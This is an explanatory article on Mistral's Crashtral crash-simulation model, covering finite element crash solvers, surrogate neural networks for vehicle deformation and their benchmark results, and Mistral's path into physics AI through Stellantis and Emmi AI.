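# Crashtral: Mistral's physics model for car crash simulation

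## How engineers compute a car crash

On 3 December 2026, the French AI company Mistral announced Crashtral (Mistral Crash Dynamics), a model that predicts in seconds how a whole car deforms when it drives head-on into a wall. *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering* (Dotson, 2026) describes it as the company's first physics model. Mistral calls the current version an early preview and plans to let anyone download the model in January 2027. Carmakers already get such predictions from finite element simulation, which divides the car into small elements and solves the equations of motion in tiny time steps. This takes hours on a computing cluster. Mistral trained Crashtral on about 40,000 of these simulations.

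### Why carmakers simulate

Engineers design the front of a car to crumple. The bumper beam and the long steel rails behind it fold up, and the folding absorbs energy of motion that would otherwise reach the cabin. Small details of the design can change how far the structure pushes into the cabin and how hard the car slows down. *CarCrashNet* (Elrefaie, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of simulated crashes, mentions millimetres of sheet thickness, the placement of spot welds and the stiffness of a rail.

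Engineers can test a design directly by building the car and crashing it. Toyota reported in 2010 that it ran more than 1,600 physical crash tests a year, each taking about 11 working days and costing about 30,000 dollars, according to figures that Elrefaie and colleagues collected. A company of Toyota's size can afford the total of about 48 million dollars a year. But each test destroys a car, which is a prototype if the design is still in development. Mistral says a new vehicle also goes through thousands of iterations, each with small changes to shape or material, and that is too many to build.

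Engineers now run most crash tests on computers. *History of crash tests*, by the German engineering contractor TECOSIM, estimates that developing a new car took about 250 simulations in 1992 and about 25,000 three decades later. Over the same period, the number of physical tests for each approval rose only from about 100 to between 120 and 180. TECOSIM sells simulations and its figures are rounded, but the scale is believable because BMW Group reports running thousands of virtual crashes every week. Safety ratings still require crashing real cars, according to the Computer History Museum's *Car Crash Simulation*.

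### The frontal test

The most important crash for Crashtral is the full-frontal test that NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, runs for its star ratings. The full width of a car's front hits a fixed, rigid barrier at 35 miles per hour (56.3 km/h). A dummy the size of an average man sits at the wheel, with one the size of a small woman beside him, both belted. The test represents a head-on collision between two similar cars of the same weight. The barrier can replace the second car because, when two identical cars meet head-on at the same speed, neither can push the other back, so the plane where they touch stays in place.

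According to NHTSA's report on a January 2025 test, a Nissan Frontier pickup hit the barrier at 56.42 km/h, which shortened its front by up to 545 mm. Stopping steadily from that speed over that distance would take about 70 milliseconds, with a deceleration of roughly 23 times the acceleration of gravity. This is only an estimate, because real deceleration is far from steady and the metal springs back a little after the impact, but the time scale is right. In physical tests of a Toyota Yaris that Elrefaie and colleagues use as a reference, the impact lasted about 100 milliseconds and the force on the wall peaked at around 550 kilonewtons, the weight of some 56 tonnes.

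In an offset test, only part of the car's front strikes the barrier, and that part has to absorb the energy alone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2025), which rates cars in the United States, notes that full-width tests put more stress on seat belts and airbags, while offset tests demand more of the structure. The difference matters for Crashtral because it predicts how the structure behaves, and every simulation in its training data is a full-width impact into a rigid wall at 56.3 km/h, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model*.

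### The digital car

Engineers first need a mesh, a digital copy of the car divided into small pieces called elements. Most of a car body is pressed sheet metal around a millimetre thick, so they model it with shell elements, which are small patches, usually four-cornered, with their thickness stored as a number. An engineer can try a thicker rail by changing that number, without changing the mesh. Engineers use solid elements for bulky components and beam elements for slender ones.

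The corners of the elements are called nodes. Neighbouring elements share nodes, which lets force travel through the metal. Each node of a shell can move in three directions and turn about three axes, so it has six unknowns. Elements of the same component form a part, such as a door skin or a rail. Connectors join the parts in the mesh and represent the spot welds, bolts, joints and adhesive used in the factory.

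Elrefaie and colleagues surveyed three public vehicle models and recorded how much computation one simulated crash of each takes. The last column gives this in core-hours. A core-hour is one processor core running for one hour.

| Vehicle | Parts | Nodes | Shell elements | Spot welds | Median shell edge | Core-hours per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge Neon | 336 | 283,859 | 267,786 | 4,197 | 12.1 mm | 95 |
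| Toyota Yaris (coarse mesh) | 919 | 393,164 | 358,457 | 5,656 | 15.7 mm | 91 |
| Chevrolet Silverado | 719 | 979,490 | 907,067 | 7,136 | 10.4 mm | 298 |

These are modest meshes by industrial standards. Mistral puts the meshes of production vehicles at over 20 million nodes.

### The equation of motion

The program that runs the simulation is the solver. LS-DYNA is the commercial standard, and OpenRadioss is an open-source alternative. What a solver computes is Newton's second law, written for every node at once:

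$$M\ddot{u} + f_{\text{int}} + f_{\text{cont}} = f_{\text{ext}}$$

Here *u* is the displacement of every node from its starting position, and *ü* is the acceleration of every node. *M* contains the masses, so the first term is mass times acceleration. The internal force *f*<sub>int</sub> is the metal's resistance to stretching and bending. The contact force *f*<sub>cont</sub> acts wherever two surfaces press on each other, as when the radiator reaches the engine. On the right, *f*<sub>ext</sub> is the external load that the crash set-up puts on the car.

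The internal force depends on strain and stress. Strain is stretch as a share of the original length. For example, a 10 mm strip of steel stretched to 10.1 mm has a strain of 1 percent. Stress is the force inside the metal per unit of area. At small strains, steel behaves like a spring and returns to its original shape when the load is removed. Ordinary body steel yields, or starts to deform permanently, at a strain of a few tenths of a percent at most. The permanent part of the strain is called plastic strain, and a crumple zone absorbs most of the crash energy through it.

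Metal in a folding rail takes stress in several directions at once, so engineers condense it into a single number, the von Mises stress. For the three principal stresses *σ*₁, *σ*₂ and *σ*₃ (the pulls or pushes along three perpendicular axes) it is

$$\sigma_{\text{vM}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2+(\sigma_2-\sigma_3)^2+(\sigma_3-\sigma_1)^2\right]}$$

When the von Mises stress reaches the yield strength of the steel, the steel starts to deform permanently. Equal pressure from all sides gives a von Mises stress of zero, consistent with the fact that squeezing metal evenly does not permanently deform it. Crashtral predicts von Mises stress and plastic strain, among other quantities, for every deformable shell element, as well as the displacement of every node.

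Crash solvers solve the equation explicitly, in small time steps. At each step, the solver uses the nodes' current positions to calculate how far each element has stretched and bent, then calculates the resulting stress and the forces on the element's corners. It finds surfaces that touch and adds the contact forces. Then it divides the total force on each node by the node's mass to get an acceleration, moves the node a little, and repeats the process. Each node's acceleration depends only on its own mass and total force, so the solver never has to solve millions of equations together. Implicit solvers do solve them together, which allows longer steps, but *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (Nabian, Chavare and colleagues, 2025) explains that they struggled with contact and folding metal.

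The arithmetic in a single step is simple, but the way the steps depend on each other makes a crash hard to compute. Plastic flow makes the force in an element depend on everything that has happened to it so far, so the solver cannot jump from the intact car to the wreck. A thin-walled rail under compression resists until it suddenly buckles, and a slight difference in thickness can decide where it folds. The fold then changes the load on the parts behind it. Two sheets exert no force on each other until they meet, so the solver has to keep searching for new contacts among hundreds of thousands of elements, including places where a crumpling sheet folds onto itself. Metal and welds can also tear. Dotson notes that each of these events can influence what happens elsewhere in the vehicle. A small design change can therefore have a large effect on the crash, which makes it hard to predict the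 result by interpolating between old simulations.

### A hundred thousand steps

How small do the steps have to be? In one step of an explicit solver, a push on a node reaches only the elements next to it. In real metal the push travels at the speed of sound. If the step is so long that sound would cross more than one element, the computation falls behind the physics, and the errors grow from step to step until the numbers are meaningless. The longest safe step is therefore about the time sound needs to cross the smallest element:

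$$\Delta t \le \frac{L}{c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{E}{\rho}}$$

*L* is the size of the element, *E* the stiffness of the material and *ρ* its density. For steel, with a stiffness of 210 gigapascals and a density of 7,850 kilograms per cubic metre, the speed of sound *c* is about 5,200 metres per second, so sound crosses a 5 mm element in about one microsecond. Simulating a 100-millisecond crash therefore takes about 100,000 steps. For a model with a million elements, that is about 100 billion element updates, not counting the search for contacts.

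Halving the edge length of the shells multiplies the work by eight, because the car then has four times as many shells and each time step has to be half as long. One tiny element, even in an unimportant bracket, can also force a shorter step on the whole model. Solvers can avoid this by adding a little artificial mass to the nodes that would need the shorter step, but the results become less accurate if the step is too long. Elrefaie and colleagues ran the same coarse Yaris model in OpenRadioss with three target step lengths. The run took 448 minutes with a step of a quarter of a microsecond, 97 minutes with half a microsecond, and 48 minutes with a full microsecond. With the longest step, however, the peak energy absorbed by the structure was 27 percent above an LS-DYNA reference, while the gap was 6 to 7 percent with the two shorter steps.

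Mistral states that a full-vehicle run takes hours on hundreds or thousands of processor cores, and up to 24 hours for the most detailed models. The upper figure is about what we get by scaling up the Silverado run in the table, although Mistral has reason to pick high figures because it is selling a faster method. The Silverado model, with just under a million nodes, needs 298 core-hours, or 2.3 hours on 128 cores. A mesh of 20 million nodes has about 20 times as many, and its elements are about 4.5 times shorter along each edge, which makes the time steps shorter by the same factor. That makes roughly 90 times the work, or some 27,000 core-hours, which is a little over a day on 1,000 cores.

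Other estimates fall in the same range, though they rarely specify the mesh. Nabian and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA and General Motors, cite more than 15 hours on a 16-processor cluster. Luminary, which has its own learned crash model, gives 10 to 12 hours as typical for the 56 km/h frontal test, according to DEVELOP3D's *Luminary launches Shift-Crash, AI for full-vehicle crash prediction*.

### Forty years of overnight runs

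Crash simulation came out of weapons and nuclear research. In 1976, John Hallquist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California wrote DYNA3D, a finite element program for simulating the impact of nuclear bombs dropped at low altitude. The Computer History Museum traces LS-DYNA back to this program. German carmakers noticed the method in May 1978, when the software company ESI Group showed engineers at a meeting in Stuttgart its simulation of a fighter plane crashing into a nuclear power plant. Seven of the carmakers later worked together to test two crash programs. According to ESI, by 1986 engineers could compute the frontal impact of a complete Volkswagen Polo overnight. The mesh had 5,555 shells, 106 beams and 5,100 nodes.

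Finishing a simulation overnight was the important threshold, because an engineer could now change the design during the day and see the result the next morning. Two years later, *FEM CRASH* (Scharnhorst, 1988) described models of about 10,000 elements and 40,000 time steps. Each simulation took about 400 million element updates, 1/250 of the 100 billion in the example above. A supercomputer could finish one in a night, while an ordinary computer of the time would have needed many days.

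Computers have become enormously faster since then, but the wait is still about a night because engineers have used the extra speed to run more detailed models. TECOSIM gives the size of a full-vehicle model as 25,000 elements in 1992 and about ten million by the early 2020s, though its own runs did shorten from a week to a day. Using more cores can make a run much faster. *Safety Simulation Sets Speed Record* (Trader, 2014) reports a simulation of a crash between two cars, with 2.4 million elements, that took 931 seconds on 3,000 cores of a Cray supercomputer. But that is still nearly 800 core-hours of computing, and a carmaker with thousands of variants to simulate gains little by finishing one in a quarter of an hour if the others have to wait for the machine. In 2014, a Cray manager expected models to grow past 50 million elements and thought they would need thousands of cores just to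 keep the turnaround time the same.

### Predicting the result instead

Instead of solving the equation again for each design, engineers can train a surrogate model on crashes that the solver has already computed. Nabian and colleagues define a surrogate model as an approximation, built from data, of a simulation that takes a lot of computation to run. Given a design, it predicts what the solver would have computed. Running the simulations and training the model can take days, but each prediction then takes seconds or less.

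Modern surrogates are neural networks, which are in effect very long formulas with adjustable numbers called parameters. Crashtral has 1.5 billion of them. To set their values during training, the computer gives the network a car whose crash the solver has already computed, compares the prediction with the solver's result, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over the whole collection of crashes, usually many times. The main measure of a crash model's accuracy is the displacement error, the distance between where the model puts a node and where the solver put it. Because the solver is the reference, a surrogate that matched it perfectly would also reproduce every error in the solver's simulation of real cars.

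Crashtral is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer processes its input as a set of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. Its central operation, attention, updates each token using information from all the others. This suits a crash, where a fold in the bumper can change the load on a part two metres further back. But attention takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs of tokens grows with the square of the number of tokens. With one token per node, a mesh of a million nodes would give a trillion pairs, and Nabian and colleagues rule out plain attention for industrial meshes for this reason. Crashtral first groups the mesh elements into patches. Razzaq reports that this turns about a million elements into about 10,000 tokens, which reduces the number of pairs to about 100 million.

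Most surrogates learn a single vehicle, so each new vehicle needs a new model and a new set of simulations. Mistral wanted a model that carmakers could adapt to their own vehicles, so it first trained Crashtral on eight different ones (pre-training). A carmaker can then briefly train it further on a few simulations of its own car (fine-tuning). A surrogate pre-trained this broadly is called a physics foundation model. Using it on a new vehicle without fine-tuning is called zero-shot use, and for now this works much less well. Razzaq reports that Crashtral misplaced nodes by an average of 106.2 mm on a pickup truck that was absent from its training data. After fine-tuning on 100 simulated crashes of that truck, the average error fell to 16.9 mm.

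## Learned crash models from October 2025 to May 2026

Until 2025, most neural networks for crash simulation modeled only part of the car. Nabian and colleagues describe one earlier network that predicted the deformation of body panels, another that replaced the calculation for rivets and screws, and a project called FEMIN that replaced large regions of the mesh with neural networks while the solver computed the rest. In October 2025, they published what they believed to be the first surrogate for all the structural parts of a vehicle at once. By the end of May 2026, four more crash models or studies had appeared. Most of them built on the same few network designs, and Mistral later compared Crashtral with several of those designs.

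### A body shell in 150 versions

Nabian and colleagues started from a public vehicle model and reduced it to the body-in-white, the welded sheet-metal shell, with about 400,000 nodes and elements of about 10 mm. They created 150 designs by varying the thickness of 33 front-end components (38 in their abstract) by up to 20 percent, then used LS-DYNA to simulate each one hitting a rigid barrier at 56 km/h. They trained the networks on 90 percent of the designs and kept only seven or eight for the final test.

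Nabian and colleagues compared two network designs, which differ in how they pass information between nodes. Each network takes the undeformed shell, with the sheet thickness at every node, and predicts where the nodes move.

One of them, MeshGraphNet, comes from DeepMind. Pfaff, Fortunato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks*, applied it to cloth, airflow and solid structures, where it ran 10 to 100 times faster than the simulations it had learned from. MeshGraphNet treats the mesh as a graph in which edges connect neighbouring nodes. Each node *i* carries a list of numbers *h<sub>i</sub>* that describes its state. In every layer of the network, each node receives a message from each of its neighbours, adds the messages up and updates its state:

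$$m_{ij} = \phi_m(h_i, h_j, e_{ij}), \qquad h_i' = \phi_u\Big(h_i, \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} m_{ij}\Big)$$

Here *e<sub>ij</sub>* describes the edge between nodes *i* and *j*, for example its length, and 𝒩(*i*) is the set of neighbours of node *i*. The functions *φ<sub>m</sub>* and *φ<sub>u</sub>* are small neural networks.

This resembles a solver, where force also passes only between neighbours. Each layer carries information along one edge, so the 15 layers that Nabian and colleagues used carry it about 15 cm on a mesh with 10 mm elements. A short range is enough for a solver, whose steps each last only about a microsecond, but not for a surrogate that advances several milliseconds at a time. In 5 milliseconds, sound travels 26 metres through steel, so a blow to the bumper has time to affect the whole car.

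Transolver, the other design, ignores the edges and works on the whole car at once. It sorts the nodes into a small number of groups called slices. For each node *i*, the network computes weights *w<sub>ij</sub>* that add up to 1 and express how far the node belongs to each slice *j*. A slice becomes a token *z<sub>j</sub>*, the weighted average of its nodes' features *x<sub>i</sub>*. Attention then operates among the tokens only, and the same weights carry the updated tokens *z<sub>j</sub>*′ back to the nodes:

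$$z_j = \frac{\sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i}{\sum_i w_{ij}}, \qquad x_i' = \sum_j w_{ij}\,z_j'$$

Nabian and colleagues used 128 slices, which gives 16,384 pairs of tokens instead of the 160 billion pairs among 400,000 nodes. Training can group nodes from separate parts of the mesh into one slice, such as all those that undergo heavy plastic strain. The slices also seem to help the network learn. *Transolver* (2024), the paper that introduced the design, compared it with a transformer that applies attention directly to mesh points. In that transformer, each point gave almost equal weight to all the others, while attention among the slices was much more selective.

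In the crash test, Transolver had the lower error. MeshGraphNet also got the overall deformation right, but its surfaces were slightly noisy. Nabian and colleagues then gave MeshGraphNet a graph with a tenth of the nodes and extra long-range edges. Its displacement error stayed about the same, and the time for one pass through the training data fell from 110 seconds to 16.

### Getting from the intact car to the wreck

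A surrogate must also predict how the crash unfolds over time. Nabian and colleagues tried three schemes with Transolver.

In the time-conditional scheme, the network receives the undeformed shell and a time, and predicts the shell at that time. No prediction depends on an earlier one, so errors cannot build up. But nothing in the network makes the state at 50 milliseconds follow from the state at 40.

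The other two schemes use step-by-step rollout, also called autoregressive prediction, which works more like a solver. From the node positions at the last two moments, the network predicts the acceleration *a<sub>t</sub>* of every node. The next position follows from

$$x_{t+1} = 2x_t - x_{t-1} + \Delta t^2\,a_t$$

With zero acceleration, the node moves as far as it did in the previous step. The new positions become the input for the next step.

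The two rollout schemes differ only in training. In one-step training, the network always starts from the solver's correct positions and predicts a single step. This is quick and stable, but in use the network has to work from its own predictions, which contain small errors that were absent in training and that build up with each step. In rollout training, the network runs through the crash on its own predictions and is corrected on the whole sequence, so it is trained to recover from its own errors. This takes a lot of memory and computation, because training has to trace every error back through all the earlier steps. Nabian and colleagues limited the sequence to 14 steps, although their data had 21.

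One-step training gave clearly larger errors than rollout training and the time-conditional scheme, which were about equally accurate. The time-conditional scheme's errors varied less from design to design than those of rollout training.

Training took a long time for such a small problem. The 8,000 passes, at 110 seconds each, took about ten days on eight NVIDIA H100 processors. One LS-DYNA run of the shell took about 10 minutes on General Motors' cluster, so engineers could have run nearly 1,500 more simulations in that time. A surrogate like this saves time only for a very large number of designs, or for cars that take the solver much longer.

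### Good displacements, poor accelerations

Nabian and colleagues examined their predictions at the toe pans, the parts of the floor under the feet of the driver and front passenger. The predicted displacement followed the solver's curve throughout the crash. Velocity was less accurate, and acceleration even less so. This is a serious weakness because occupants' injuries depend heavily on how abruptly the car slows down.

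Nabian and colleagues suspect that the cause is their loss, the error measure minimized in training, because it counted only errors in position. The network computes accelerations on the way to positions, but training did not correct them as long as the positions came out right, and a small error in position can accompany a large one in acceleration. They suggest adding velocity and acceleration to the loss, which they had not yet tried.

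Their models also leave out stress and the tearing of metal, and do not estimate how reliable each prediction is. Elrefaie and colleagues later criticised the data for covering only a bare shell, without doors, wheels, suspension or interior parts, and for varying only thicknesses. They also pointed out that NVIDIA and General Motors did not release the simulations, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

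### Designs that use more of the geometry

Two months later, NVIDIA researchers published *GeoTransolver* (Adams, Ranade and colleagues, 2025), an extension of Transolver. Information about the original shape can fade as features pass through many layers, so GeoTransolver computes a description of the geometry once and feeds it into every layer. This description combines features from each point's neighbours, collected within a small radius and a larger one, with conditions that apply to the whole simulation, such as the speed. In each layer, every point draws on the slices, as in Transolver, and on this description. The network learns how to weigh the two. GeoTransolver was more accurate than Transolver on a bumper beam and on a body shell.

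NVIDIA's *structural mechanics* (2026) offers MeshGraphNet, Transolver and GeoTransolver as ready-made code for crash prediction. This helps explain why these designs appear in nearly every later study.

Razzaq names a model called SMART as the strongest competitor in Mistral's single-vehicle test. This is probably the aerodynamics model in *SMART* (2026). Transolver and similar models take the simulation mesh as input and struggle with meshes that differ from those in training, so SMART works from the raw shape instead. An encoder turns the shape into a compact representation, and a decoder uses attention over that representation to compute the physics at any chosen point. The network updates its representations of the shape and the physics together, layer by layer. The published model covers only airflow that does not change over time, so using it for a crash would require adding a way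 to handle time.

### Whole cars

In April 2026, the simulation company Luminary launched SHIFT-Crash, which it called the first physics AI model of whole-vehicle crash dynamics. The model learned from 5,000 simulations based on the 2010 Toyota Yaris, 33 times as many as Nabian and colleagues had, and predicts stress as well as deformation. According to DEVELOP3D, Luminary describes it as a reusable model that keeps what it has learned about crash physics from one vehicle programme to the next. But the training data come from a single car, so they can't be used to judge how well this works.

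The following month, Elrefaie and colleagues, from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, released the public dataset CarCrashNet. It contains 825 frontal crashes of complete vehicles, with 500 of the Yaris, 250 of the Dodge Neon and 75 of the Chevrolet Silverado pickup. They simulated these in OpenRadioss after checking it against LS-DYNA and physical tests. They varied only three numbers for each vehicle. One is the impact speed, from 50 to 64 km/h, so the fastest crash has 64 percent more energy than the slowest. The other two scale the thickness of the front supports and of the lower rails by up to 10 percent in either direction. The scaling applies to 27 groups of sheets in the Neon and 78 in the Silverado, but all the supports become thicker or thinner together.

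CarCrashNet also has 14,742 simulations of a bumper beam with its crash boxes (the short crushable tubes behind it) hitting a pole. The simulations vary seven quantities, including the strength of the two steels and the diameter and position of the pole. The whole dataset takes up 6.65 terabytes.

Elrefaie and colleagues also built their own model, CrashSolver, which assigns mesh parts to the structural groups engineers already use, such as the bumper, the rails, the cabin floor and the pillars. A small attention network processes each group separately, so it can learn local folding without handling the whole car at once. It condenses each group into a summary, and a transformer applies attention among the summaries, so that what happens in the rails can affect the prediction for the cabin floor. Adjoining groups exchange further detail through message passing along their boundaries. A decoder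 then outputs the displacement of every node at all later times at once, without a rollout.

They compared CrashSolver with Transolver, GeoTransolver and FIGConvUNet. FIGConvUNet applies convolutions, the operation behind many image models, to the nodes. The table shows the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors.

| Vehicle | Training runs | Test runs | CrashSolver | GeoTransolver | Transolver | FIGConvUNet |
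|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Yaris | about 400 | 50 | 21.8 mm | 21.8 mm | 22.6 mm | 21.9 mm |
| Dodge Neon | about 200 | 25 | 32.8 mm | 34.4 mm | 33.9 mm | 34.0 mm |
| Chevrolet Silverado | 56 | 15 | 61.5 mm | 79.2 mm | 84.0 mm | 102.7 mm |

CrashSolver ranks first on all three vehicles. It beats the next best model by 22 percent on the Silverado and by 3 to 4 percent on the Neon. On the Yaris it leads GeoTransolver by only 0.004 mm, and GeoTransolver has the lower mean absolute error. Elrefaie and colleagues conclude that dividing the car into components helps most when the structure is large and complex. That may be right, but the Silverado also had by far the fewest training runs, and a model with the car's structure built in might need less data. The benchmark cannot separate these two explanations.

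The choice of measure can also make the same prediction look much better or worse. CrashSolver's error on the Yaris is 1.5 percent relative to the nodes' positions and 9.0 percent relative to their displacement, which is how far they moved. The second figure is more informative because position is measured from a fixed origin and can be large even for a node that hardly moves. On the Silverado, the error relative to displacement is 17 percent.

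### Cheaper attention on the body shell

Also in May 2026, NVIDIA and General Motors returned to the body shell in *High-Fidelity Industrial Crash Dynamics Prediction via Geometry-Aware Operator Learning* (Akhare, Nabian and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls its data "Full-Vehicle", but the data matches the earlier shell, with 150 designs, 33 varied thicknesses and about 400,000 nodes. However, the paper reports that a single simulation takes more than an hour, compared with the 10 minutes reported earlier.

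They kept GeoTransolver's description of the geometry and replaced its slices with a method called FLARE. The network learns a fixed set of 128 queries *G*. In one step, each query collects information from all the points of the car, and in the next, each point collects it back from the queries:

$$Z = \text{softmax}(GK^{T})\,V, \qquad Y = \text{softmax}(KG^{T})\,Z$$

*K* and *V* are two sets of features that the network computes from the points, *Z* is the information the queries have collected, and *Y* is the updated information at each point. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The resulting attention is low-rank, meaning that a much smaller set of numbers can describe it, because everything passes through 128 queries. The change halved the attention blocks' peak memory.

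It also made the predictions more accurate. With Muon, a recent method for adjusting a network's parameters during training, the error on the shell was 33 percent lower than GeoTransolver's and 44 percent lower than Transolver's. With the more common Adam, it was 17 and about 28 percent lower. On a bumper beam, the error with Muon was only 7 percent lower than GeoTransolver's. The remaining error on the shell was 0.9 percent. Because the networks output positions, this is probably a percentage of position and not comparable with CrashSolver's 9.0 percent.

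Predictions of acceleration at the toe pans improved as well. On the driver's side, the mean squared error was 77 percent lower for the FLARE version trained with Muon than for Transolver trained with Adam, which roughly halves the typical error. Much of this improvement came from the optimizer, since switching Transolver from Adam to Muon without the new attention reduced the squared error by 62 percent.

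Akhare and colleagues also compared ways of handling time again, using GeoTransolver. They added a one-shot scheme, in which the network outputs the positions at every moment in one pass. Over 14 steps on the shell, all three schemes had nearly the same error, but a pass through the training data took 6 seconds with one-shot prediction, 41 with the time-conditional scheme and 62 with rollout. Rollout diverged when they extended it to 25 steps. It was also unstable on the bumper beam, with 50 steps, where the time-conditional scheme was the most accurate. This is fairly strong evidence against long rollouts, at least for these networks. Razzaq reports that Crashtral avoids them by predicting the state at any chosen time directly.

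### Contact in a side impact

Researchers at the Spanish carmaker SEAT and the engineering company IDIADA did use a rollout, over 15 moments. *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (Curtosi, Ruiz Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) covers a simulated car hitting a pole sideways at 33 km/h. The pole is 254 mm across, so the force falls on a narrow strip of the car's side, where there is little structure to absorb it. The researchers ran 200 simulations of one car in the solver PAM-CRASH, varying the pole's position and the thickness and shape of parts around the door sill. They trained the networks on 150 of these simulations to predict the motion of about 280,000 structural nodes over 70 milliseconds.

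They combined both ways of moving information through the car. Message passing captures local detail, attention then connects distant regions, and a second round of message passing refines the result. MeshGraphNet-Transformer (MGN-T), which four other researchers published earlier in 2026, also combines the two. It keeps MeshGraphNet's graph and adds transformer-style processing across the whole structure, because messages between neighbours take too many layers to cross a large mesh. Mistral later included MGN-T in its comparisons.

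Curtosi and colleagues also added a block to handle contact between parts. The mesh edges never change, so a door panel and the seat frame behind it have no connection in the graph even when they collide. At every step of the rollout, the contact block searches the predicted positions for nodes that have come close together and keeps a limited number of pairs for each node. It uses these pairs to correct the features before attention spreads the effect through the car.

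The table gives the error averaged over the crash, the error at the end of the crash, and the error in survival space. Survival space is the distance between the post behind the front door and the tunnel along the middle of the floor. Positive errors in survival space are the dangerous ones, because the model predicts more room for the occupant than the solver does. GeoFLARE is GeoTransolver with a FLARE-type attention, and models whose names begin with "Mesh" are the combined models.

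| Model | Message passing | Contact block | Average error | Error at 70 ms | Survival-space error (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeshGeoFLARE | yes | yes | 3.2 mm | 6.0 mm | −4.2 ± 10.1 mm |
| MeshGeoTransolver | yes | yes | 3.4 mm | 6.0 mm | −4.3 ± 10.6 mm |
| GeoFLARE | no | no | 3.9 mm | 6.9 mm | −1.3 ± 10.6 mm |
| GeoTransolver | no | no | 4.1 mm | 7.4 mm | −0.9 ± 10.3 mm |
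| MeshTransolver with contact | yes | yes | 4.1 mm | 7.9 mm | −3.9 ± 11.7 mm |
| Transolver | no | no | 4.9 mm | 9.2 mm | −2.8 ± 11.5 mm |
| MeshTransolver | yes | no | 13.6 mm | 27.9 mm | +46.0 ± 15.2 mm |
| MeshGraphNet | yes | no | 16.2 mm | 32.9 mm | −5.6 ± 50.5 mm |

Curtosi and colleagues stress that the contact block cut MeshTransolver's average error from 13.6 to 4.1 mm. But plain Transolver, with neither message passing nor a contact block, had an error of only 4.9 mm. Adding message passing almost tripled that error, and most of the contact block's improvement reversed this increase. The study does not establish why message passing raised the error. All eight models were trained with the same settings, which may suit some of them badly, and MeshGraphNet had only six layers in this study. The two best models use both message passing and contact, but neither was tested without contact,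 so the results don't show how much each component contributed.

One argument for the combined models is that they predicted smoother deformed surfaces than GeoTransolver and GeoFLARE. Those two models had low average errors, but their surfaces had irregularities, visible from the side, that would make it harder for an engineer to judge the structure.

Survival space was hard to predict even for the best models. Their errors scattered by about 10 mm, although the error over all nodes was only 6 mm at the end of the crash. The mean error alone can mislead, since MeshGraphNet's was −5.6 mm but its errors scattered by 50 mm. Errors in survival space matter more than the average over all nodes to an engineer who wants to know whether a design leaves enough room.

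A prediction takes 2.6 seconds on one graphics processor. Curtosi and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 20,000 times over a full industrial simulation, which takes 10 to 15 hours. But their networks were trained on simulations from a reduced model that took about 15 minutes each, so the demonstrated speed-up is about 350 times, which is still enough to cut a night of simulations to a few minutes. Their models predict side impacts at a fixed 33 km/h, which deform a different part of the car and involve much less energy than CrashSolver's frontal crashes at up to 64 km/h. Their lower average error, 3.2 mm against 21.8 mm, therefore does not show that their models are better.

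### One car at a time

None of these studies tested a single model trained on several complete cars. Nabian and colleagues used one body shell, as did Akhare and colleagues. Luminary used the Yaris, and Curtosi and colleagues used one SEAT car in one type of crash. Elrefaie and colleagues used three vehicles, but in their main benchmark they trained and tested on each one separately. Their results show that the same design can work for a small sedan and a large pickup when trained on each, but not whether training on the sedan would help with the pickup.

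The networks were also much smaller than Crashtral, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Curtosi and colleagues' networks had between 0.8 and 1.7 million, and Akhare and colleagues' largest had 5.7 million.

Nabian and colleagues left open whether their models would work on radically different geometries. Elrefaie and colleagues hoped that their data would support work on generalising across vehicles. Akhare and colleagues proposed training on many vehicle structures, materials and types of impact to build a foundation model that could predict how a new car would crash with few or no extra simulations. In October 2026, *BAT-NO* (2026), a transformer for predicting crashworthiness, still dealt with individual vehicle components.

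## How Mistral came to crash simulation, February 2025 to December 2026

None of these crash models came from Mistral, which was known for its language models. In May 2026 it bought the Austrian startup Emmi AI, gaining a team with experience in physics surrogates. It announced Crashtral a little over six months later.

### Stellantis

In February 2025, Mistral announced a partnership with Stellantis, the carmaker that owns Jeep, Peugeot, Fiat and Opel. The two companies expanded it that October at Italian Tech Week in Turin. Stellantis said then that they had worked together for 18 months, so the first projects date from about spring 2024. They had used Mistral's models in a new in-car assistant and in business and engineering work.

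The October agreement set up two teams. The Innovation Lab develops custom AI tools, focusing on sales and aftersales, while the Transformation Academy turns prototypes into tools for everyday use across the company. Engineering was to follow later. Stellantis did not mention crash simulation in the announcement, so Crashtral probably did not begin with this agreement. But the partnership gave Mistral a long relationship with a very large carmaker, which later became one of the first companies to test the model.

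### Emmi AI

On 19 May 2026, Emmi AI (2026), a two-year-old company from Linz, announced that Mistral was acquiring it. In April 2025 it had raised 15 million euros in what it described as the largest seed round (a startup's first big round of investment) in Austrian history. Neither company disclosed the purchase price. Invest in Austria's *Mistral AI acquires Austrian AI startup Emmi AI* (2026) cites insiders who put the price in the hundreds of millions.

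Emmi built surrogate models, the best known of which predict flow. NeuralDEM, from November 2024, predicts how large masses of particles, such as grain or powder, move through industrial equipment. The conventional method has to compute the motion of both the particles and the surrounding gas or liquid. AB-UPT, from June 2025, predicts fluid flow, such as the air around a car, on meshes of more than 100 million cells. Mistral's *Physics AI research that’s shaping the industry* (2026) also lists a December 2025 study of highly turbulent flow.

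Experience with such large meshes is useful for crash simulation, since production vehicles also have very detailed meshes. But a car in a wind tunnel keeps its shape, while in a crash its parts fold, hit each other and tear. It is less clear how much Emmi had already done on crashes. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Johannes Brandstetter, said the company had worked on automotive safety testing. The Next Web's *Mistral buys Vienna’s Emmi AI to put physics into its industrial pitch* (2026) says Emmi's models simulate material stress, among other things. Mistral therefore probably had some relevant work to build on in May.

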